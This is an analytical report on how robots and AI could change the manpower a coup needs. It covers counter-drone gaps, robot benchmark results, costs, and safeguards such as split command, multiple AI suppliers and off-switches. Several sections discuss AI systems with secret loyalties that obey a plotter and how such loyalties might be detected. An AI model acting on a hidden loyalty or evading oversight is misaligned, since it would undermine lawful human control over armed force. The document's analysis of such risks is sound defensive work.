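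Military bases have similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) found that more than 20 documents covered the use of counter-drone systems and that some contradicted each other. A large percentage of installations had no approval to use the systems, partly because officials had to buy and test the equipment before they could apply. The Pentagon replied that it had given base commanders wider authority the previous month, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

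Berlin is at an earlier stage. The city plans to install radio sensors, radar and cameras, mainly around government buildings, according to ITnews, which cites the newspaper BILD. The city has not decided how to bring a drone down without hurting people below.

None of these audits tested a capital against a coup. CSIS quotes an American admiral who did not want agencies "looking around the room" for the decision maker in a crisis. A coup would make the legal confusion worse, because the two sides would be fighting over who the decision maker is.

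### What crowds do about machines

Crowds have sometimes stopped machines without any special equipment. In November 2019, protesters in Santiago, Chile, pointed dozens of green lasers at a police drone, which then came down. Videos show the beams meeting on the drone but not why it descended. The light may have disrupted its camera or sensors, or the operator may have decided to land it. Lasers can also injure eyes and endanger crewed aircraft.

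In August 2019, protesters in Hong Kong sawed down lampposts fitted with cameras and sensors because they suspected the government of using them for face recognition, which the government denied.

Opposition to police robots has mostly been political. New York's police ended a contract for a robot dog in 2021 after a public outcry, though the city bought two in 2023. San Francisco's legislators voted in late 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme emergencies, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Such campaigns can reduce the number of armed machines plotters could take over, but they could not stop a coup already under way.

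People can easily stop some ground machines, such as driverless taxis. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several on fire, and the operator, Waymo, suspended its service in the area. Designers make these cars stop in uncertain situations to avoid injuring anyone. Plotters could program a robot to keep going, but it might then run people over, and witnesses might film it.

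A blocked street could stop a small robot more easily than a squad of soldiers. The Smart Birds robot weighs 120 kilograms, travels at up to 15 kilometres per hour, and has ground clearance starting at 15 centimetres. A pile of rubble could stop it, and once stranded it may block the robots behind it. A few adults could probably lift it if nobody was guarding it. Soldiers can climb over the same pile, take it apart or find a way round through a courtyard, and they can help a colleague who gets stuck.

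Heavier vehicles, however, can push barricades aside, some legged robots can step over low ones, and drones can fly over all of them. Barricades also delay ambulances and loyalist troops. People who approach an armed robot rely on its operator or software not to fire.

### Advantages on each side

Loyalists know the building they are defending, and they can lock doors, hide the people the plotters are looking for, and switch off the mains power and wireless networks that robots might use. Cutting the power would matter more on the third day than in the first hour, because plotters would probably bring charged batteries. It could also disable the defenders' own cameras and electric locks.

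Plotters can choose when to attack, and the defenders may have only a few people on duty, as was the case at the Gaza fence. Plotters inside the state may know the site as well as the guards do, especially if they once served in the president's protection detail, as Tigri did in Benin.

The government's own machines may be the hardest to stop. Guards expect to see army vehicles and police drones around a ministry, and their equipment may identify these as friendly. The guards could lose most of the 90 seconds trying to find out who had sent the machines.

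Replacing the guards with machines would make the defence depend on whoever controls the software. Suppose a building has twenty guards, and each has an independent 5% chance of joining the plotters. On average one will join, and it is practically impossible that all twenty will. If one software system runs all twenty posts, and the plotters have a 5% chance of gaining control of it, the average loss is still one post, but there is a 5% chance of losing all twenty. Human guards are less independent than this example assumes, because a trusted captain may bring his whole shift with him, but he still has to persuade them.

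The 5% figure is invented, but protective services do have ordinary security weaknesses. FedScoop's *Secret Service put protectees, employees at risk with mobile device security blunders* describes an audit in which one employee said the agency had never wiped their phone in eight years and 20 international trips. The audit did not cover guns or gates, but an agency that struggles to manage its phones may also struggle to protect an automated guard.

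A government could reduce the risk by keeping human guards at the most important doors, letting them switch off the machines by hand, and preventing any single software update from reaching every post. Plotters would then have to recruit the guards too.

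## How soon robots could do the missing manual work

Guards and plotters can already use machines to watch, block and shoot, but most of the work that still needs people is manual. To search a ministry, a robot has to open unfamiliar doors and climb stairs blocked with furniture. At a checkpoint, it has to search bags and coats. To detain a leader, it has to hold a struggling adult without injuring him. Plotters also need human mechanics unless robots can repair other robots.

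### How a robot turns pictures into movements

Many of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on large amounts of pictures, video and text, so it can already connect the word "mug" with the look of a mug. They then train it on demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and each joint's movements. From these recordings, the model learns to predict the movements from the images.

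When the robot works by itself, the model receives the latest images, the current joint positions and an instruction such as "put the mug on the coaster". It produces a target position for every joint and gripper, or 14 numbers for a typical robot with two arms. The motors move towards the targets, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Demonstrations are slow to collect, so some developers train robots in simulation instead. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2025) describes DoorMan, a door-opening program for Unitree's G1 humanoid. A first program practised on simulated doors and was given the handle's exact position. A second program learned to copy the first using only a camera and readings from the robot's joints, then practised without copying, using a signal that marked success. The second program has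 to produce new joint targets 50 times a second, partly because the robot must keep its balance while pushing against the door's spring.

Engineers can also write out the steps of a task themselves. Calvert, Penco and colleagues (2026) did this in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* for Alex, a humanoid built at a research institute in Florida. An expert puts actions such as walking and turning a handle in order, then adds checks and second attempts.

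### Unfamiliar rooms and people who resist

A model trained on demonstrations learns which movements usually follow which images. In a new room, the light, clutter and table height are different, so the robot may reach a few centimetres too far to one side. The missed grasp then produces an image unlike those in the training data, and the next movement is likely to be worse.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a set of tests for robot models, measured this in simulation by changing the background, lighting, clutter and objects. The score of the model that did best in familiar scenes fell from 22 to 1.6, where 100 means completing every task. *X2Real* (2026) found a smaller drop for its developers' own model, which succeeded in 53.9% of simulated trials in familiar conditions and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. Training on more varied scenes helps a great deal. A version of DoorMan trained only on plain grey doors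 opened 5% to 20% of unseen simulated doors, depending on the type. Training with many materials and kinds of light raised this to between 81% and 86%.

A person who resists can respond to each of the robot's movements by twisting, dropping to the floor or grabbing its arm, whereas a drawer slides one way. To teach a robot to hold a person, developers would probably need many examples of robots gripping people who fight back, which would be dangerous to record. Cameras also give little information about how hard the robot's hand is squeezing, and too much force can break a person's arm.

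Robots can recover from simpler interference. While Alex was opening a door, a person on the other side pulled it out of the robot's hand four times. Alex's software detected that the door was not where it should be, and the robot tried again. But when somebody stood in the doorway, Alex waited for the way to clear.

### Results in homes, offices and factories

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, compared eight AI systems in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries and factories. Local staff chose a feasible task using whatever objects were at hand, and two systems attempted it in turn on the same robot, without the staff knowing which was which. In 5,699 comparisons, no system completed more than 13% of its tasks in any category, such as opening and closing things or using tools. The systems completed 30.7% of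 the tasks that staff rated easiest and 0.4% of those rated hardest. Some of the researchers had also built one of the systems.

Robots did much better when developers could prepare them for a particular job. In a separate part of the study, five models each trained on 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded on the same robot in the same place as the test. The best model succeeded in 93.6% of 125 trials on a two-armed robot, in tasks involving drawers, cups and a microwave. Preparation was not enough for the G1 humanoid, which failed all 625 trials across the five models. Its tasks were carrying a box, folding a towel and three other household jobs.

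*RoboDojo* also tested ten models on real two-armed robots. Each model attempted each of 18 tasks ten times, after training on 100 demonstrations per task. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its trials. People steering the same arms succeeded every time, so the arms could do the work and the failures came from the software.

Robot models can score much better in their developers' own tests than in others. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports that its model succeeded in 33.6% of trials on 11 real tasks, compared with 12.7% for π0.5. In the *RoboDojo* tests, π0.5's success rate was almost the same, but StarVLA-α's was only 1.7%. The two tests used different tasks and training data, so the gap doesn't show that anyone exaggerated, but it does show that a model's score on one set of tasks is a poor guide to its score on another.

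Robots have had their most promising results with doors. Xue and colleagues report that DoorMan got through real doors it had never seen 83% of the time, compared with 80% for expert human operators steering the same robot and 60% for beginners. The developers ran this test themselves, and the paper's main text does not give the number of real-world trials. Calvert and colleagues' robot, Alex, opened a push door in 11 of 11 attempts and a pull door in 12 of 12, but all the attempts were on the same laboratory door on the same night. They did not have Alex walk through the doorway because they thought it might damage itself.

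A wheeled robot has opened doors in buildings full of people. In a 2025 study by Schulze and colleagues, described in a longer 2026 work with the same title as the Alex paper, the robot carried objects and messages in a care home and a university building. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80% of 40 runs at the other, and handled more than 88% of the doors at each.

Even that rate would be a problem when searching a ministry. If a robot had an independent 88% chance of opening each of 50 doors, it would open all of them in only about one in 600 searches. Allowing three independent attempts at each door would raise the chance of opening all 50 to 92%, but a robot that fails to open a door once will probably fail again. Schulze's doors were also unlocked, or at least meant to open for the robot, and none were barricaded.

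The closest tests for the other abilities are much easier than the real work.

| Missing ability | Closest test or case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening unfamiliar doors | A humanoid at unseen doors | 83% success |
| Searching a bag | Arms packing a backpack | 1 success in 100 trials |
| Restraining and carrying a person | A humanoid carrying a box | No success in 125 trials |
| Climbing cluttered stairs | The police robot Roscoe in a house | Reached the basement, but a man knocked it over and shot it |
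| Repairing a robot | Arms plugging in a charger | No success in 100 trials |

The backpack and charger results combine all ten *RoboDojo* models, including some very weak ones. But even the best model packed the backpack only once in ten trials and never plugged in the charger.

### Demonstrations and hidden operators

Company videos give a much more favourable impression, because they usually show one successful run in a place the company chose. Academic tests have a milder form of the same weakness. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), they are often narrow and usually involve fewer than 15 trials at a time. With so few trials, luck can greatly affect the results. Even Alex's 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

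Sometimes a person is controlling the robot remotely. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests with help from remote operators. 1X has been more open about this with Neo, a home robot it began selling in October 2025 for $20,000. If Neo does not know how to do a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee steer it.

Having people steer robots by hand would be the quickest way for a plotter to get useful manual work out of them, as the perfect score of *RoboDojo*'s human operators suggests. But the plotter would then have to trust an operator for each robot at work, a requirement that is hidden when a video doesn't show the operator.

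### Production, prices and uses in 2026

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to over 40,000. The lowest is from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). One Chinese industry body counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and the head of another claimed over 40,000, according to Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). These industry bodies may define a humanoid more broadly than the research firms do, and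 they have an interest in a high number.

All these counts exceed the roughly 13,000 robots shipped in 2025. American companies are far behind. Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) puts Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics at between 150 and 500 robots each that year.

Prices are falling too. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reports that Unitree cut its price from more than $50,000 to $27,300 within 12 to 18 months, with some deals under $20,000. It adds that Unitree's humanoids are reputed to be of little use outside entertainment and research. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) puts high-end industrial models in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

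Sources disagree about how buyers use the robots. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses account for more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment, data collection and research over the next five years, which implies it has not yet done so. The firms may partly be classifying the same robots differently, since a robot that greets shoppers could count as commercial or as entertainment. Some robots work on factory lines, but Liao describes these lines as trials.

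Armed forces are interested in the research. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work on Alex through projects called SquadBot, and a further agreement is called "Breaching". In the published experiments, which were peaceful, Alex opened doors and sorted coloured balls.

### Eighteen dollars an hour, or less than one

Forethought cites $18 an hour as the current cost of running a humanoid robot. Todd (2025) doesn't state that figure in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, but his assumptions produce almost the same one. He assumes that a robot lasts three years and works around the clock, for a total of 26,280 hours.

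| Cost per hour | $100,000 robot | $10,000 robot after expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $3.80 | $0.40 |
| Maintenance | $3.80 | $0.40 |
| Electricity | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Running the AI | $10.00 | Close to zero |
| Total | About $17.60 | About $0.80 |

The lower purchase price comes from a rule of thumb that costs fall by 20% each time total production doubles. Ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would cut the price to about a tenth. Todd also assumes that algorithms get about three times more efficient every year, which makes the AI cheap.

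The purchase price is already falling faster than he assumed, but his figure for working hours looks optimistic. A humanoid with a two-hour battery spends part of the day recharging, and few robots have run continuously for three years. At eight hours a day, the $100,000 robot would cost about $33 an hour. The estimate also counts every hour the robot runs, whether or not it completes its tasks. If it fails at nine tasks in ten, even $1 an hour may be expensive once the cost of cleaning up after it is included.

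### Why forecasts differ

Optimists expect AI to speed up robotics. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, which requires no better robots. In a later stage, fully autonomous factories make more robots. Todd calculates that the world's car factories process enough material for about a billion robots a year, and thinks they could switch to making robots in under five years if robots were good enough to create the demand. He guesses that very advanced AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than past ones.

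Some evidence suggests that general AI progress carries over to robots. In 901 of the *RoboColosseum* comparisons, a general-purpose AI system such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 competed with a model built for robots. The general-purpose system got further with the task in 394 cases and the robot model in 265, with 242 ties. If that continues, robots could improve whenever the general systems do, without waiting for enough demonstrations. More robots also produce more data. Luo Jianlan, chief scientist at AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, told Xinhua that wider deployment would lead to better models.

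Progress could be slower because of the hardware. Hands need to be strong, sensitive and durable at once, and switching to a new robot body can undo earlier progress. The institute that built Alex had cut the time an older robot took to get through a pull door from 106 seconds in 2021 to 27 seconds in 2024. Alex took 45 seconds, partly because its waist turns less far. An expert needed more than 11 hours to write Alex's first complete door routine, though a later one took two hours.

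IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial buyers want 99.99% reliability. The American manufacturer Agility has reportedly reached this in some specific jobs, but not in general-purpose work. To get from a 12% failure rate, roughly that of Schulze's robot at doors, to 0.01%, the rate must halve about ten times. That would take about a decade if it halves every year, or less than three and a half years if it halves every four months. Nobody has measured the pace of improvement for long enough to choose between these estimates.

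Todd himself is cautious about timing. Unless car factories switch to making robots, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years, with output doubling every year. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 robots in 2026 and half a million by 2030, growth of roughly 70% a year. That is very fast for a factory product, but half a million is far below Todd's billion.

Robots will probably learn to open doors, search bags and restrain people at different times. They can already open many doors, and a government that lets developers record demonstrations in its own buildings could get reliable results there fairly soon. Searching an unfamiliar bag depends on the general handling skills that *RoboColosseum* measured, and robots still mostly fail at even the easy tasks. Restraint will probably come last, because it requires using those skills on a person who resists, with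 little room for error. Plotters could tolerate more failures than a factory could, since they need the robots for days rather than years, but a single mistake during restraint could kill a captive they need alive.

### From better software to robots in a capital

A developer can copy a better model to thousands of computers in a day, but the model can't guard a ministry until there are robots for it to control. An army has to choose a robot, pay for it, wait for delivery, test it, train a unit to use it and decide when it may use force. These steps produce contracts, budget lines, exercises and new rules that legislators, journalists and other officers can notice. Public objections can add years, as they did with the New York police's robot dogs.

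Limited production alone is a weak safeguard against a small robot force. The 147 robots in the earlier example of 100 guarded posts would be about 0.25% of the humanoids that Smart Analytics Global expects companies to ship in 2026. A warehouse order of that size might go unnoticed. It would stand out much more in a country that refuses to buy Chinese robots, because 147 is a large share of what an American manufacturer shipped in 2025. Replacing the 7,000 police on duty in a restless city of a million people would take more than a tenth of world production.

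The delay would also be shorter if robots were already in place. If an army has bought several thousand unarmed humanoids to load lorries, a software update could one day let them open doors or grip people, with no new factory or delivery for outsiders to notice. Forethought recommends a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Officials applying this rule would have to count unarmed robots too, and they could require the same approval for an update that adds a physical ability as for the purchase of a new weapon.

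## How many trusted people would still be needed

For now, each physical job in a coup combines tasks that machines can do alone, tasks they can do with an operator, and tasks that only people can do.

| Job | Machines do now | Machines do with operators | Only people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a building | Follow a route scanned beforehand | Look into rooms; drive defenders out of a trench | Search every room; deal with the people inside |
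| Holding a building | Detect movement and raise an alarm | Fire on people who approach | Deal with staff who need to get in |
| Detaining a leader | Recognise his face | Guide someone who has surrendered | Restrain him; keep him alive |
| Running a checkpoint | Match faces; lock a turnstile | Fire at people who break through | Search cars; correct mistakes |
| Controlling a crowd | Record faces | Give warnings; drop tear gas | Make arrests; calm people down |
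| Cutting communications | Filter websites | Shut down networks from a distance | Guard sites; stop engineers from restoring service |
| Keeping machines running | Recharge at a dock | Drive back for service | Clear jams; repair faults; recover stranded machines |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so machines could reduce the number of people on each job but not replace them all. The size of the reduction depends largely on how many people steer and repair the machines.

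### A rough count

Suppose a coup without machines takes *N* soldiers, counting every shift, and machines replace a share *s* of them. The machines cover *P* posts, each post needs *o* operators at a time, and the operators work in *k* shifts. The plotters have *F* machines, each of which needs *m* support staff. The number of people still involved is

*H* = *N*(1 − *s*) + *P* × *o* × *k* + *F* × *m*.

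The following illustrative example assumes that machines replace 30% of 1,000 soldiers and cover 100 posts, with operators working in three shifts. It uses 150 machines, close to the 147 in the earlier example of 100 guarded posts. It also assumes one support worker for every five machines, which is between the earlier estimates of one for every three and one for every six.

| Assumption | Soldiers left | Operators | Support staff | Total |
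|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 30% replaced, one operator per post | 700 | 300 | 30 | 1,030 |
| 30% replaced, one operator per ten posts | 700 | 30 | 30 | 760 |
| 30% replaced, no operators | 700 | 0 | 30 | 730 |
| All replaced, one operator per ten posts | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| All replaced, no operators | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The last two rows assume 500 machines at 333 posts.

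Guarding 100 posts in three shifts takes 300 soldiers. Using machines with one operator per post takes 300 operators plus the 30 support staff, which is more people than the soldiers they replace. The plotters need fewer people only if *o*, the number of operators per post, is below 0.9.

Ukrainian operators of large parked robots can cover three or four sectors at once. If guarding a post takes about as much attention as watching a sector, the total falls to between 805 and 830. The blog Wild Pines (2026) reports that three people can control 8 to 25 aerial drones, which would put the total at about 770 to 840. But those drones attack areas that people have already chosen, so that ratio is a poor guide to how many people are needed to watch doors. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes drone swarms as immature and says they still need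 at least one pilot.

The count also depends on how many soldiers each machine replaces. If every post had needed two guards, machines at 100 posts would replace 600 soldiers, and the total with one operator per post would be 730.

Once an operator can handle ten posts, full autonomy reduces the number of people needed by only 30 more. Another 700 soldiers are needed for tasks that machines can't do, so better robot hands would shrink this conspiracy far more than better navigation would.

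### What the total leaves out

The formula counts the people who have to act, each of whom can refuse. A total of 760 does not mean that 760 people know about the coup in advance.

Operators may be easier to deceive than soldiers on the spot, because they see only what the cameras show, and their superiors can tell them they are protecting a ministry from attackers. A soldier at the door can hear the crowd and talk to the staff. Armies could make operators more likely to refuse by teaching them which domestic orders are unlawful and giving them someone outside their unit to call.

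Operators are also hard to replace quickly. According to Steckler, Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot of first-person-view drones needs about three months to become even minimally effective.

Having fewer operators makes each refusal more damaging. Suppose the plotters have 100 posts, each operator on duty has an independent 5% chance of refusing (an invented figure), and nobody can take over the posts of an operator who refuses. On average, the plotters lose five posts however many operators they have. With one operator per post, the chance of losing ten or more posts is about 3%. With one operator per ten posts, it is about 40%, because a single refusal loses ten posts.

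The formula also counts a colonel and a private as one person each. In Seoul, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he told reinforcements to wait at a bridge. Teleoperated robots under his command would have waited too. A system that sent the president's orders directly to the robots might remove only a few officers from the count but help a plotter more than replacing hundreds of guards would.

### If machines could replace everyone

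In Forethought's most extreme case, a plotter has no human supporters. In the formula, *s* is then 1, and *o*, *m* and *H* are all zero.

But the total reaches zero only when robots have hands that can do all the manual work, software that works without operators, and the ability to repair one another. If only the ability to repair is missing, the coup in the example still needs 100 support staff. They might learn of the coup too late to act on the first night, but they could stop the robots within days by refusing to service them.

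Davidson told Filan that it is a simplification to imagine robots replacing soldiers one for one. He expects hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, which would make it harder for one person to gain hidden control of everything. That variety also means plotters might not need a humanoid that can do everything a soldier does, if they can find other machines for each part of the job.

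Forethought expects military competition to speed up automation. Steckler, who draws on his experience as a US Army aviation officer, partly agrees. He thinks a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of the barriers to autonomous drones, but that replacing Chinese components, building factories, and reorganising units and supply chains would still take time. His account supports the claim that a war could speed up automation, but not that an army could automate itself in a few weeks.

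### If people remain necessary for years

RAND and the Atlantic Council both doubt that robots will replace infantry soon. The Atlantic Council cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who says robots already take some soldiers out of danger but can't yet replace people at scale.

Steckler gives stronger evidence. Every uncrewed system still needs at least one pilot, he writes, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, even as autonomous technology became more widely available. The United States has also been slow to buy autonomous machines. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand within 18 to 24 months under its Replicator programme, but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline.

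This evidence comes mostly from wars and preparations for war. A plotter in a capital would face less jamming than a Ukrainian brigade and could leave many robots parked, so he might need fewer operators. An army's headcount also includes people the plotter would not have to trust beforehand, such as a mechanic who charges the robots thinking they are for an exercise.

The number of people needed can also fall sharply without reaching zero. If a plotter had to tell everyone in advance, and each person had an independent 1% chance of informing, going from 1,000 people to 200 would raise the chance of keeping the secret from practically zero to 13%. RAND is probably right about the next few years, but a conspiracy could shrink a long way before robots allowed one person to act alone.

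### If a loyal minority is enough

Plotters may not need to replace most of an army if most of it stays out of the way. In an example Davidson gave Filan, a tenth of a human army seizes important buildings, threatens the senior commanders and announces that it has wide support. Each of the other soldiers gives in because he expects the rest to. Davidson accepts that the minority would lose if the other soldiers were sure of one another's continued support for the president.

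In the automated version described earlier, 10% of the machines secretly obey the plotter and the other 90% do nothing, which favours whoever moves first. The designers might have chosen inaction with good intentions, since it seems safest for a machine not to shoot when it can't tell which government is lawful.

The example depends on almost all the other machines staying idle. In an army of 10,000 machines, the plotter would control 1,000. If 1,000 of the other 9,000 resisted, they would match his force in number. Human units might also resist and try to activate the idle machines.

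Even if the 90% do nothing, the loyal 10% still have to do the work. A thousand machines could surround a parliament, but if none of them can carry a struggling lawmaker downstairs, it doesn't matter that the other 9,000 stay idle. At the ratio used above, the thousand machines would also need 200 support staff. Davidson's argument implies that a plotter needs less force, but the physical bottleneck is mainly the kinds of work machines can do.

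Executive coups may need little force for a different reason: the leader already controls the state. This is plausible but hard to test, because the best troop counts come from attempts to remove a government. Venezuela, Davidson's main example, supports it, because its presidents did not have to storm the courts or the legislature. South Korea is a counterexample, because President Yoon had to stop a vote that same night and the roughly 280 soldiers at the National Assembly would not do it. Robots' physical limits therefore matter much less to a president who can wait than to one who needs an immediate result.

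### Presidents, generals and company executives

Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects are the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. These groups would start with very different resources.

| | Head of state | General | Company executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People already under command | Ministries and police; formally, the armed forces | His own units | Employees, almost none of them armed |
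| People he still has to win over | Those who would have to use force against lawmakers, judges or protesters | Other commanders, and officials afterwards | Nearly everyone |
| What obedient machines would add | Force that soldiers and police might refuse to use | Force if his own troops refuse, but little authority over other units | An armed force |
| Main obstacle to controlling the machines | Laws, legislators and officers who resist | Shared command and other branches of the military | Audits, rival suppliers and the need to hide any secret loyalty |

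An executive would need machines the most. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to stage a coup. One reason he gave is that manufacturers have needed soldiers to use their weapons, and those soldiers are loyal to the law. The other is that armies buy from several companies, which would have to conspire. Robots that need no soldiers would remove the first obstacle, and a single dominant AI company would weaken the second. Companies have caused coups before, such as one that an American fruit company arranged abroad, but Davidson describes that as a military coup, so it still relied on soldiers.

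In June 2023 the private army of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Russian mercenary company Wagner, marched towards Moscow, but he called it back the same day. He already had thousands of armed fighters, whereas the head of an AI company would first have to get robots into an existing army or build a private one.

An executive would also have to hide what he was doing. Davidson points out that an investigator with an old copy of a company's AI model could discover a secret loyalty years later, using a test that did not exist when the company trained it. A president, by contrast, can openly try to make military robots obey him, although Davidson thinks this would go against the spirit of the US Constitution.

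A general is in between. He can move troops at once, and he needs machines mainly where those troops might refuse. But robots that obey him would not make other generals obey him. Lower-ranking officers may have a better opportunity than generals to change whom the machines obey. Davidson thinks the people who buy and install the software would be better placed to do this than the commanders who use it.

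### Splitting command and supply

One way to reduce the risk is to make a robot force depend on several people who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from commanding enough machines for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of robots, so a general would have to go through them, as he does with soldiers. Or a large group of robots could act only after several people had approved the order, with more approvals needed for bigger changes of objective. Perhaps a court could also veto unlawful orders.

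Suppose no officer may command more than 20 machines. A fleet of 150 then needs eight officers. If each independently has a 30% chance of refusing to attack a crowd, the figure used earlier, the chance that all eight obey is about 6%. A commander could raise that chance by appointing friends, so someone else would need to control the appointments.

The main drawback of requiring approvals is delay. An army under attack can't wait for a court, and an enemy could paralyse it by killing the people who approve orders or cutting their communications. A government could require approvals only for operations at home, where a few minutes' delay usually matters less than in battle. A president might then try to avoid the approvals by claiming that the country was under attack, so the law would have to specify who decides whether it is.

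Buying from several suppliers protects against hidden loyalties and shared software faults. Forethought warns that having different robot manufacturers is not enough if they all use the same developer's AI, and it wants several independent AI developers too. Davidson proposes that one developer's system control each robot and another developer's system be able to shut it down. If each system had an independent 5% chance of secretly serving a plotter, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. However, a plotter who controlled only the shutdown system could switch off loyal robots, leaving them as idle as the 90% in Davidson's other example.

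Buying from several suppliers also costs more, and suitable suppliers may be hard to find. Steckler notes that each different system an army uses adds to the work of storing, tracking and transporting parts, and that larger defence companies tend to buy smaller ones. According to the website Vision of Humanity, combat and support robots share a manufacturing base, including batteries, sensors and motors. An army could therefore buy from three companies and still depend on one factory for a vital part.

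In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Davidson said that if an AI developer automates its research, it would be much safer to keep people in charge of each automated team than to have every AI system report to one person. This oversight takes staff time, and competitors that skip it may move faster.

### Lawful orders

Designers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders. Forethought considers three ways to decide what the AI should do when the law is unclear, and finds a danger in each.

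| How the machine settles an unclear case | Danger |
|---|---|
| It follows what the authors of its rules intended | The authors may have intentions that nobody else can see |
| It follows what a committee or court would decide | The committee or court could seize power itself |
| It makes its own reasonable interpretation | It may act on a loophole that nobody expected |

Davidson suggested to Filan that a machine could predict how judges would rule if they acted in good faith. This would prevent a court from declaring itself the government, although people might disagree about what good faith requires.

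A machine could also follow the law too strictly. Filan objected that the United States began with an illegal revolt against Britain, and that countries may sometimes benefit when part of the state breaks away. Davidson conceded that an automated army would have some answer to such questions built in, even if its designers had not thought about them. Checking that orders are lawful would help defend a good constitution, but could also help a dictator whose decrees are technically legal.

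Forethought also proposes a simpler but more speculative rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. They could still fight abroad, or against foreign invaders and hostile AI at home, but only human soldiers could respond to an armed uprising by citizens. The weapons would not have to judge whether a protest was lawful, but they would still have to distinguish citizens from invaders.

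US policy is much vaguer. A Pentagon directive requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Steckler calls it deliberately loose. An army would also need to test whether its machines refuse unlawful orders, but in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74% and the budget by 80%.

If the checks fail, people need a way to stop the machines. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. However, a plotter could also use the switch to stop machines that were defending the government. Several people could hold switches for different parts of the force, but stopping all of it would then take longer.

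### People at the door

Keeping people in guard and police posts is the most direct way to stop *s* from reaching 1. A government could require human guards at its parliament, palace and broadcaster, and human police at demonstrations. Plotters who wanted to use those forces would then have to persuade, deceive or replace them.

Unlike machines, people need wages, sleep and training, and some will die in attacks that could have hit a robot instead. Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded the company that makes the Phantom MK-1 humanoid, says there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers", according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026). He has a commercial interest in that argument, but the Casla Institute, which criticises AI soldiers, also accepts that robots could save lives and that people panic and are not always more restrained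 than machines. These are stronger reasons to use robots on a battlefield than outside a parliament, where a guard is valuable partly because he can refuse an order.

Human guards may obey a coup leader, as Tejero's civil guards did. They could also lose to a robot force that the army kept for use abroad, so the rule would have to cover where those robots are, who can move them and who controls their ammunition.

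A leader who wants to seize power may try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought expects some to survive because other powerful people would lose influence without them. It also thinks many potential plotters would act only if an easy opportunity appeared. Leaders who don't know who will hold power next also have a reason to support limits now, though this reason is weaker for a president who expects to stay in office.

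Commanders in the field can also keep some control. According to Steckler, the captain of a US warship delayed an AI-based software update in 2024, during fighting with the Houthi movement in Yemen, because he was unsure about using the system in combat. If every commander could do this, a hostile update would not reach the whole force at once, but urgent repairs might also be delayed.
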